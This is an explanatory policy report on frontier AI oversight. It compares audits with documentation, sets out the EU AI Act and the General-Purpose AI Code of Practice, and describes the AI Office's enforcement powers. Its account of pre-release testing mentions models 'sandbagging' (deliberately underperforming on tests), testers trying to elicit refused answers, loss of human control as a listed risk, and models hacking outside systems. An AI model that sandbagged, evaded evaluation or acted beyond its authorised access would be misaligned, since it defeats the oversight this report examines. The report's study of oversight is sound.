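# Mandatory independent audits compared with documentation and codes of practice in the oversight of frontier AI

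## What documentation, codes of practice, evaluations and audits are

Frontier AI developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Governments worry that these models could help someone build a biological weapon or mount a large cyberattack, or that people could lose control of them. Governments oversee the developers in two main ways. Under a documentation regime, the developer itself writes, files or publishes evidence about its models and practices. Under an audit regime, an independent party examines evidence that the public cannot see and reports a conclusion against stated criteria. The European Union, California and New York rely mainly on documentation. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Cooley.

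Both regimes respond to the fact that a developer knows far more about its models than any regulator or customer does. Its staff know which tests they ran, on which version of the model, and which results they left out of the published account. Public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened bad results (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). Even within the company, directors, senior managers and staff on other projects often cannot tell whether their colleagues follow its safety rules (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*).

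Few people would want developers to publish everything, even though that would close the gap between what developers know and what outsiders can see. Developers hold back some of their analysis of how an attacker might use a model to make a weapon, because it could help the attacker. They also keep quiet about how they guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. An outsider therefore has to accept an edited account or rely on somebody who has seen the rest.

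### The instruments

A safety framework is a developer's own set of written rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. It typically names a level of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company will add once a model reaches that level. Homewood and colleagues count twelve companies that had published a framework by May 2025.

A framework covers what the company intends to do, while a model card covers what it did for one release, including which tests it ran, what the results were and what the model is for. A system card also covers the filters and tools around the model. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found the cards uneven. Some mention outside testers without naming them, and many leave out the test methods.

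A code of practice is a voluntary text that explains how to meet a legal duty. The duty binds every company the law covers, and signing the code is one way to show compliance. The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) in July 2025. Signatories describe a model's risks and safeguards in a document called a model report. They send it to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. A code sets out what signatories must do and write down, but it adds no evidence of its own.

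In an external evaluation, people independent of the developer test a model. Most of these evaluators get little more access than a paying customer, who can send the model questions and read its answers. A compliance audit examines the company's conduct. The auditor reads release records and interviews staff to check whether the company did what a law or its own framework requires.

The term "audit" is used inconsistently, which causes confusion. Homewood and colleagues use it only for checks of legal duties, and call a check a "review" when the company volunteers for it. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI audit" more broadly, to mean checking a company's claims and judging its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. They wrote in January 2026 that frontier AI auditing in this full sense did not yet exist.

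In a regulator's inspection, a public authority uses legal powers to demand documents, question staff or test a model. The authority can usually follow a bad finding with an order or a fine, whereas a private auditor can only report what it finds.

| Instrument | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Against what criteria | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | Nobody, unless a law or contract appoints someone | The developer's own thresholds | The public |
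| Model or system card | The developer, sometimes with results from outside testers | Any reader | Tests that the developer selects | The public |
| Code of practice | The developers that sign it | The authority that enforces the legal duty | The commitments in the code | Chiefly the authority |
| External evaluation | Outside testers, with the access the developer grants | The testers | Tests that they choose or agree with the developer | The developer, and others as far as the contract allows |
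| Compliance audit | The developer's records and staff, plus the auditor's own checks | The auditor | A law or the developer's framework | Often the board and regulator in full, the public in summary |
| Regulator's inspection | The developer, under legal compulsion, plus the regulator's own tests | The regulator | The law | The regulator, and the public if it publishes a decision |

### Truth, compliance and adequacy

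An outsider may want to know whether a developer's statement is true, whether the developer followed its own rules, or whether those rules are good enough. A yes to one of these questions doesn't answer the others, though people often conflate them.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to asking every new model 100 questions about making a nerve agent before release, and to holding back any model that answers more than 60 correctly. It reports that its latest model answered 41 correctly, and an outsider who reruns the test gets the same result. The report is true, but the company's logs may show that staff ran the test a week after release, which breaks the framework. If they ran it on time, the company kept its rules, but a chemist might still conclude from those 41 answers that a poisoner would need little else. Another developer might set a sensible limit and test on schedule,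 but publish a score of 41 when its logs record 55.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance from adequacy, and their proposal covers only compliance. A company could therefore pass such a review every year with a weak framework, or with rules worded so that nobody can break them. They quote an early framework in which OpenAI called its own risk thresholds "speculative", and an Anthropic framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions, wording that gives an auditor very little to check.

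### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two audits of the same company can justify very different amounts of confidence. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for checks on matters other than historical financial accounts, sets out the terms accountants use to describe this difference. Its central concept is engagement risk, the chance that the practitioner reaches the wrong conclusion when the information contains a material error.

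In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner reduces that risk to an acceptably low level. The practitioner has to evaluate each relevant control's design and use evidence beyond staff interviews to confirm that the company put it in place. In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and may rely on interviews and on whether trends look plausible, examine fewer items, and perhaps not test controls at all. For the invented developer, limited assurance might mean asking the head of safety when the nerve-agent test took place and looking at one release file. Reasonable assurance would more likely mean sampling releases and comparing the time stamps.

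The wording of the conclusion gives the level away. Under reasonable assurance the auditor makes a positive statement: the company complied, in all material respects, with the criteria. Under limited assurance the auditor writes only that nothing came to light to suggest otherwise, and must add that the assurance is "substantially lower". Neither is a guarantee. Even for reasonable assurance, the auditor asks the company for a written statement that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of, so some reliance on the company's word remains. (Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels of their own for AI, the highest of which would rule out deliberate deception.)

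Under the accountants' standard, a practitioner may take on an assurance engagement only if the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. If they are not, the practitioner has to decline unless a law compels the work, and a report written under that compulsion may not claim to follow the standard. A legislature can therefore order an audit of frontier AI before anyone has agreed on the criteria, but accountants' own rules would not allow them to call the result assurance.

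### The case for audits

Brundage and colleagues base their argument on the fact that, without outsiders, companies check their own work. They see two problems with this. First, the people who built a model may fail to imagine how it could do harm, and a close-knit team tends to talk itself out of its doubts. Second, the company gains from an early release, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off too soon. Documentation fixes neither problem, because the same people write it. Publishing more helps only up to a point, because outsiders cannot see the confidential details and often could not interpret them if they did. Brundage and colleagues compare this to Boeing's 737 MAX, where regulators left too much of the certification to the manufacturer and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns.

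The evidence from AI is thinner. Government institutes in Britain and the United States tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. These were external evaluations of models, not audits of companies. They support the claim that outsiders catch things insiders miss, but they are weaker evidence that an annual compliance audit would do so. For evidence on audits, Homewood and colleagues turn to other fields, where researchers found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and that some tell a reviewer what they have not told their managers, while others keep quiet for fear of retaliation.

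There is also an economic argument for mandatory audits. A careless developer can publish the same safety claims as a careful one while spending less on safety. If customers and insurers cannot tell the two apart, the careless developer has a competitive advantage. Credible audits would let customers and insurers see the difference, though mainly if every developer has to undergo one, since otherwise the firms that volunteer bear a cost their rivals avoid.

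*Frontier AI Auditing*, which makes this case, has several co-authors who work at METR or Apollo Research, organisations that already evaluate models and could expect to do some of the auditing. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and the paper openly discusses weak points in it, several of which support the other side.

### The case for documentation

Nobody yet knows what good practice looks like, so rules made too early may entrench ineffective policy, while delay leaves society exposed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, calls this an evidence dilemma. On this view, California was right to let the companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them. Government bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators learn what a stricter rule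 should contain.

Audits, by contrast, need existing standards to measure against. Brundage and colleagues concede that frontier AI has no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed audit criteria, and that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards. An auditor can therefore certify that a company kept a vague promise. If the public takes the certificate to mean that the model is safe, people would be worse informed than if they had only the company's own account, which they know to distrust.

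Auditors are also scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team. No existing type of firm comes close to that on its own. Homewood and colleagues compared six types and found that the big accounting firms know compliance work but little about frontier AI, while the evaluation firms have the opposite problem. They suggest pairing the two, though this requires extra contracts and makes it somewhat less clear who is responsible for the result.

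Giving outside reviewers access also creates a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents at public firms between 2000 and 2020 in which a third party was the source. In one well-known case, they write, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's customer data. Still, that is a small number for two decades across all public firms, and they consider abuse by a reviewer unlikely. They list ordinary precautions such as supervised reading rooms and logs of every file a reviewer opens. The risk seems to justify tight controls on access but to be only a weak reason for refusing it.

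The lack of an agreed standard is the more serious objection, but it affects some audit tasks more than others. Judging whether a framework is adequate requires some agreement about how much risk is too much. Checking compliance requires only that the company's rules are clear enough to tell when they have been broken, and checking whether a published score matches the log requires no theory of safe AI.

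### How laws mix the two

No existing law relies purely on audits or purely on documentation and codes of practice. The Illinois statute requires developers to publish a framework and report on each model, and the auditor then works largely from those documents. Cooley notes that developers may meet many of the disclosure duties with system cards they already produce. California does not require developers to be audited, but it has defined a "covered AI audit" and will require those who conduct one to register with the state, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. New York does not require audits either, but it has launched a centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's regulator review the frameworks companies submit, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

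The Californian approach that Singer and colleagues defend is itself a mixture, since they rely on government to verify what companies disclose and urge the state to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington advocacy group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her point applies to all of these combinations. If no one has the power to order a repair or delay a release, a damning audit report only documents the problems it finds.

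## The European Union's rules: what developers must document and when outsiders must test

In the European Union, a regulator has legal powers to act on evidence of problems with a frontier model, but most of that evidence comes from the developer. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, requires developers to keep records and manage risks. The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to let outsiders test some models before release, with two exemptions. It leaves the decision to hire an auditor largely to the developer.

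### Which models the Act covers

Article 51 classifies some general-purpose models as models "with systemic risk", and their developers have extra duties. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the Code's vice-chairs, reprints the definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and it must be able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

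A developer would struggle to tell from this definition whether its model belongs in the class, so the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion additions or multiplications). The developer can contest the presumption, and the Commission can change the threshold.

When the Code came out in July 2025, the threshold captured every frontier model, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025). The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter worried that the threshold would soon capture too many models. In a statement published with the chapter in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years.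 They urged the Commission to update the threshold, make it quicker to contest, consider thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier. Too low a threshold would also strain outside testing, because every extra model it captures needs a qualified evaluator or a valid exemption.

### What the Act requires

Article 53 gives four duties to providers of general-purpose models, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to the companies that build products on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

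Under the Code's transparency chapter, the AI Office receives the technical documentation only if it asks for it. The Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request, and may request only items strictly necessary for its task at the time. The Code encourages companies to consider publishing some of the documentation, but doesn't require them to publish any.

Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to see whether they misbehave, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattack. The requirement to bring in outside testers comes from the Code, not Article 55, so a developer that hasn't signed the Code hasn't promised to meet it.

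These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

### What signing does, and who has signed

Article 56 provides for codes of practice that help companies meet these duties. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign and follow the Code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance another way. Companies that don't sign must demonstrate compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

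UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* (2025) overstates the legal effect of signing the Code when it tells companies that adherence should give them a "presumption of compliance". Under the Code's own objectives, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so a company could follow every measure and still be found to have broken the law. The Code also creates no new legal duties, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. A signatory that ignores a measure loses its easiest way of showing compliance, but the AI Office would still have to show a breach of the Act.

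By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code appeared, that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are not on the list either.

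Of the 21 signatories, the safety chapter affects only the few that develop the most advanced models. The signatories include most of the leading American developers. The main companies missing are Meta and the Chinese developers. The Act still binds them if they offer their models in the EU, but they haven't accepted the Code's more detailed commitments.

### One model, from framework to release

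If a signatory wants to release its most capable model yet on Monday 1 March 2027, the chapter's text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, requires the company to approve its safety framework by 15 February, two weeks before release. The deadline is earlier if the company notified the Commission about the model more than four weeks before 15 February. After approving the framework, the company has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy, so the AI Office may first see it a week before the public gets the model.

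The company must always consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also look for other systemic risks. For each of the four specified risks, its framework defines "risk tiers", which are levels of dangerous capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model can do. The framework also lists safeguards for each tier and estimates when a future model will pass the highest tier the developer's models have reached.

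The company writes these tiers, and the Code sets no numerical limit on capability. The hypothetical developer from the previous section, which allowed a model to answer 60 of 100 nerve-agent questions, could keep that limit under the Code if it explained why the remaining risk was acceptable. The company is the first to judge whether that explanation is adequate.

During development, the company runs light, often automated tests at points it has chosen, such as after a certain amount of training. Before release, it must do a full assessment. Testers must try to bring out everything the model can do, using at least the skill and tools of the attackers they are worried about. They must also guard against "sandbagging", where a model does worse on a test than it could. Part of the testing must be open-ended, so testers can find abilities they didn't expect. They also test the safeguards, for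 example by trying to get the model to answer requests it normally refuses.

The company then compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin, because testers may have missed an ability and users may find a way around a safeguard. If the company finds the risk acceptable under its own criteria, it may proceed. If not, it must hold back or restrict the model, add safeguards and assess the risk again. The chapter contains no step at which the AI Office approves a release.

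A "marginal-risk" clause would let a company relax its limits when rivals have already released models with similar risks. The AI Office addressed these clauses in July 2026 at a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, its forum for discussing the Code with signatories. It wanted companies to use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. Without that restriction, one careless release could lower the standard for every developer with such a clause.

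### The model report

The model report is the main evidence the AI Office receives about a particular model. Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out its contents. The company describes the model, its versions and how it should behave, and provides the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user types anything). It explains in detail why it considers the risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would make them unacceptable. It also describes how it decided to proceed and whether outsiders influenced that decision.

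Measure 7.3, which covers the tests, is probably the most useful part for a sceptical reader. The company must report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, how it ran and scored each test, and how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities. It must also compare the risk with and without safeguards, and state what access and resources its own testers and any outside evaluators had. Brundage and colleagues found that model cards often leave out these details.

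For each relevant evaluation, the company must attach at least five random samples of what testers put into the model and what came out. The company draws the samples itself. Five samples show a reader what the test looked like, but they are too few to check a score. If the company had marked one answer in ten wrongly, a reader who checked five would have about a 41% chance of seeing any mistake. If it had marked one in a hundred wrongly, the chance would be about 5%, and the reader would need to check roughly 300 answers to raise it to 95%. The AI Office can learn more by asking for a "sufficiently large number" of further samples.

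The AI Office should have access to the report by the day of release, without redactions unless national security law requires them. Measure 7.7 allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith. In the example, that would move the deadline from 1 March to 22 March. The company still has to send an interim report without delay, but that report need only cover its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. The test results, samples and outside evaluators' reports can arrive up to three weeks after release.

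The company must update the report when something seriously undermines its case for safety, such as an incident, new tools for the model or a better test. If the company's own change to the model calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment and report before users get the change. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will arrive within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

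| Document | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The AI Office | Within five business days of the company's approval |
| Model report | The AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later after an interim report |
| Updated model report | The AI Office | Within five business days of approval, and usually every six months for the most capable models |
| First report on a serious incident | The AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
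| Detailed records of the model's design, tests and safeguards | The AI Office, if it asks | The company keeps them for at least ten years after release |
| Summaries of the framework and model report | The public | If and insofar as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The public sees little of this documentation. Under Measure 10.2, companies publish summaries and may remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information. The condition in the table also lets them argue that publication isn't necessary at all. Companies can choose to say more, as OpenAI did when it outlined how its work aligns with the Code shortly before enforcement began (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Such an account is still the company's own description of its conduct, and outsiders can't compare it with the full model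 report.

### Outside testing before release

Appendix 3.5 contains the Code's strongest requirement for independent evidence. In addition to running its own tests, a company must have independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk, unless an exemption applies. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, good information security and, if they see confidential material, an agreement to protect it.

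Under the Code, an evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions. The Code doesn't specify how large a fee would create financial dependence. The company chooses the evaluator and explains the choice in the model report.

On paper, these evaluators get far more access than a paying customer. Appendix 3.4 covers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, relevant training data, earlier test results and, where appropriate, the model's written reasoning and internal calculations. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most risks and methods. For a release on 1 March, testing of that length would have to start by 1 February.

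Companies must include any available reports from the evaluators in the model report, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep an evaluator's full report from the AI Office. The company must separately report all relevant evaluation results, which limits this loophole, but the missing report would still matter if the evaluator disagreed with the company about what the results meant.

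#### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference can be any model that was on the market before the Code was published, or one that has since gone through the full assessment and whose model report the AI Office has received. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

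The company then compares the two models. It must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks (quick standard tests). The company may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk. It must also know of no other difference that would foreseeably make the new model materially more dangerous.

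Copies of the Code word this comparison differently. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, PDF of July 2025) refers only to "relevant" benchmarks and lists architecture and affordances (including the tools a model can use and the settings in which it operates) among the differences that a company must consider. The Future of Life Institute's copy requires benchmarks of both general capability and capability specific to the risk, but omits architecture and affordances from the list. The PDF's wording makes it clearer that new tools could disqualify a familiar model from the exemption, while the Institute's makes it harder to claim the exemption without testing for the risk in question.

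The exemption is sensible for a small, cheap version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because another month of testing would waste evaluators' time. But a model from before the Code can serve as the reference even if no outsider ever tested it. On a literal reading, a company could also compare each new model with the previous one, find only a small increase each time, and go several generations without an outside evaluation. The Code limits this by requiring a safety margin for uncertainty and a justification in the model report. However, the company makes the first judgement, and the AI Office may not see the justification until after release.

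#### The exemption when no evaluator is available

A company can also go ahead without outside evaluation if it looked for qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. In the March example, the company would have to publish the call by 4 January to leave time for the search and the testing. If it finds nobody, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and it must justify its use of the exemption in the model report.

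Some such exemption was probably unavoidable because so few organisations can do this work. Without one, a shortage of evaluators would block releases even by careful companies. But a company that wants to avoid scrutiny has little reason to make its offer attractive to evaluators. The Code requires adequate access, time and resources for evaluators once they are appointed, but it doesn't specify the terms on which a company must advertise for them. The AI Office would have to look at the company's call for evaluators, and perhaps at who applied, to tell a real shortage from a half-hearted search.

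### Outsiders after release

Measure 3.5 gives outsiders a second chance to find problems. After release, a company must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the model's written reasoning if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It must also publish its criteria for choosing evaluators. It can't train its models on their tests without permission or retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It can normally delay publication of their findings by no more than 30 business days. This limit is valuable because it lets evaluators publish results the company dislikes.

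Models that are "similarly safe or safer" are exempt here too. The company also decides how many evaluators are adequate and may set different criteria for access to the less protected version. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the AI Office and signatories discussed how information from real-world use could complement tests before release. This information comes mainly from the companies, so outside evaluators remain the main independent check on it.

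### Where the Code stops short of an audit

All of these outsiders test the model, and none of them has to carry out a compliance audit.

Measure 1.3 requires a review of this kind, but the company does it itself. At least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to doubt the framework, the company must assess whether the framework is adequate and whether staff have followed it. It must record any breaches and the reasons for them, and plan how to fix any that could recur. The assessment covers the right questions and goes beyond the compliance-only review that Homewood and colleagues propose. The weakness of self-review is that staff who report a breach are reporting on their colleagues and perhaps on the executives who set their pay. Companies must send the AI Office any updated framework, but the chapter doesn't require them to send the assessment that led to the update.

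Measure 8.1 of the Code covers who is responsible for managing risk. It requires companies to arrange internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance for the board or another independent body. Third-party auditors, "if available", are among those who could provide it. A company could reasonably read this as permission to rely on its internal audit department. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of this part of the Code, finds that Measure 8.1 needs clarification more than the measures around it, and offers a checklist for companies.

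For cybersecurity, Appendix 4.5 provides for regular independent reviews where the company's internal expertise is inadequate, but the company again makes the first judgement about whether it is. The Code's nearest equivalent to an audit is therefore either internal or optional, although a signatory may have to accept weeks of outside testing of the model itself.

### The drafts and the objections

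Independent experts wrote the Code over nine months, with comments from companies, civil society and researchers. They produced three drafts before the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025, about two months later than planned. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that even passages they had left unchanged might not be kept.

The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 18 commitments, 16 of them only for models with systemic risk. The final Code has 12, ten of them for such models. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 detailed measures under these commitments, 32 of them in the safety chapter. The third draft contained no performance indicators and said not to expect any in the final version. This makes the Code hard to audit. An auditor could easily check whether a company met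 a five-business-day deadline, but many of the most important measures require whatever is "appropriate" or "state-of-the-art", and two competent auditors could disagree about what qualifies.

Outside assessment was one of the main points of dispute. After the third draft appeared in March 2025, industry bodies complained about "burdensome" external risk assessments and the rules on copyright and transparency, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*. One industry submission argued that the Code should merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only if three conditions were all met: the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the company lacked the expertise to assess them, and it could find a qualified assessor. The submission also wanted more flexible forms of outside help in place of deep access to the model. Industry comments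 on an earlier draft made a similar argument about testing after release, and suggested that bug bounties (rewards for people who report flaws) and outside research could be sufficient.

The final text gives industry part of this. It requires outside evaluation before release, and evaluators are supposed to get deep access. But a company is exempt when its model adds no material risk or when it can't find an evaluator, and these two exemptions closely match the first and third of those conditions. The exemptions also have good practical reasons, so the match doesn't prove that lobbying produced them. The second condition would have done the most damage, because a company with a strong internal team could have avoided outside testing altogether. The drafters didn't adopt it for model evaluations, though a version of it survives in the rule on security reviews.

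The requirement also seems narrower than the external *risk assessments* that industry bodies had objected to, which would cover a company's wider judgement about how a model might cause harm and whether the danger is acceptable. Appendix 3.5 requires only external *model evaluations*. An outside team may find that a model can help design a pathogen, but the company alone decides what follows from that finding.

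Groups that favour outside scrutiny responded fairly warmly to the result. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* welcomes the requirement for external evaluation of some models, because it brings in expertise that a company may lack and makes the findings easier to trust. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The chairs who wrote the chapter described it as the best framework of its kind in the world.

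Other comments concern matters the drafters could not settle. UGGC Avocats considers it somewhat regrettable that the Code is voluntary, and Meta's refusal to sign it illustrates the problem. The chairs were more worried that the text would become outdated, so they asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and to allow emergency updates in rare cases. They also wanted a dedicated channel for employees to report problems to the AI Office, because they considered existing legal protections for whistleblowers too limited. Such a channel would partly make up for the lack of an audit, since an employee may know that a company broke its framework even when the model report doesn't show it.

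## How the European AI Office checks what developers tell it

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could ask developers for evidence but could not penalise them for refusing. In March, an official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share information, even the mandatory summary of training content (Bertuzzi, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, 2026). The Office can now demand documents, test a model itself, require changes and impose fines. Legally, these powers belong to the European Commission, which acts through the Office.

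### Four powers and their triggers

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models come from four articles of the AI Act (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

| Article | What triggers it | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | The Commission needs information to assess compliance, or its Scientific Panel makes a justified request | Demand the documents the Act requires, and any further information it needs |
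| 92 | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk | Test the model, or appoint experts to test it |
| 93 | The Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate; for new safeguards, an evaluation must first have raised serious concern | Require compliance or new safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| 101 | The developer breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, gives a false or incomplete answer, or refuses access to the model | Fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

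The Commission can request information under Article 91 without suspecting wrongdoing. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn of the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Suppose an employee tells the Office that the invented developer from the first section published a nerve-agent score of 41 when its logs record 55. The Office could demand the logs. If the developer sent doctored ones, it would risk a fine for the false answer as well as for any breach the real logs revealed.

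The Office can also evaluate a model directly under Article 92, but it must first consult the AI Board, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. To check compliance, the Office must also have found the developer's information insufficient, though it can investigate a systemic risk without that finding. The article gives a formal alert from the Scientific Panel as the main example of a reason to start an investigation, but doesn't require one.

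The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, published on 21 July 2026, sets out how much access the Commission can demand. The Commission may ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach, including model weights, source code and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It may also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' work, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This is a useful precaution, because a developer that could read the logs would learn which dangers worried the Office and could train the model to pass those tests.

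The Commission chooses the outside experts through an open call or directly from the Scientific Panel. It has to consider whether an expert shares owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, presumably because few people have the necessary skills and many of them have worked for a developer. The developer can object to an expert but can't pick a replacement, whereas under the Code it picks its own evaluators.

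Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative. It doesn't mention Article 55, which contains the safety duties for the most advanced models. Before the Commission can require new safeguards, it must carry out an evaluation that gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on restricting or recalling a model contains no such condition. On a literal reading, the Commission could therefore recall a model without the evaluation it needs to require new safeguards, though a court would presumably expect strong evidence before upholding a recall. A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the Office, and the Commission may make them binding.

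The Office doesn't approve releases, but the July regulation allows the Commission to keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in writing. It has five years from the breach to impose the fine. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

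### The first requests

The Office first used these powers in late August 2026, after AI models had hacked into outside companies' systems. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first requests for information to 24 August. A legal commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but this is too late for the first requests, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that a Commission spokesman had confirmed them.

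The press coverage also doesn't make clear whether companies had to reply, but those that received a request under Article 91 did, whatever its title. According to Mätzler, the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules on AI systems (products such as chatbots, as distinct from the models inside them), a company may ignore a "simple" request, though it can be fined for a misleading reply. Mondaq explains this distinction and treats requests about models as binding. The official text of Article 91 supports that view, because it has no separate category of simple requests and states that the provider "shall supply" the information.

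According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for digital policy, said on 9 October that one group of about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and another of about 20 had received questions about copyright and training data. Mondaq reports more than 30 companies in the copyright group alone. Virkkunen's figures fit better with Borak's report, which gives "more than 30" as the total.

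The safety questions covered much of what the Code leaves to the developer's judgement. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* reports that the Commission asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The question about recommendations may be the most revealing, because a developer can mention an outside test in its model report without showing that anyone acted on it. Virkkunen said that the Commission had also sent companies guidance on conducting external evaluations.

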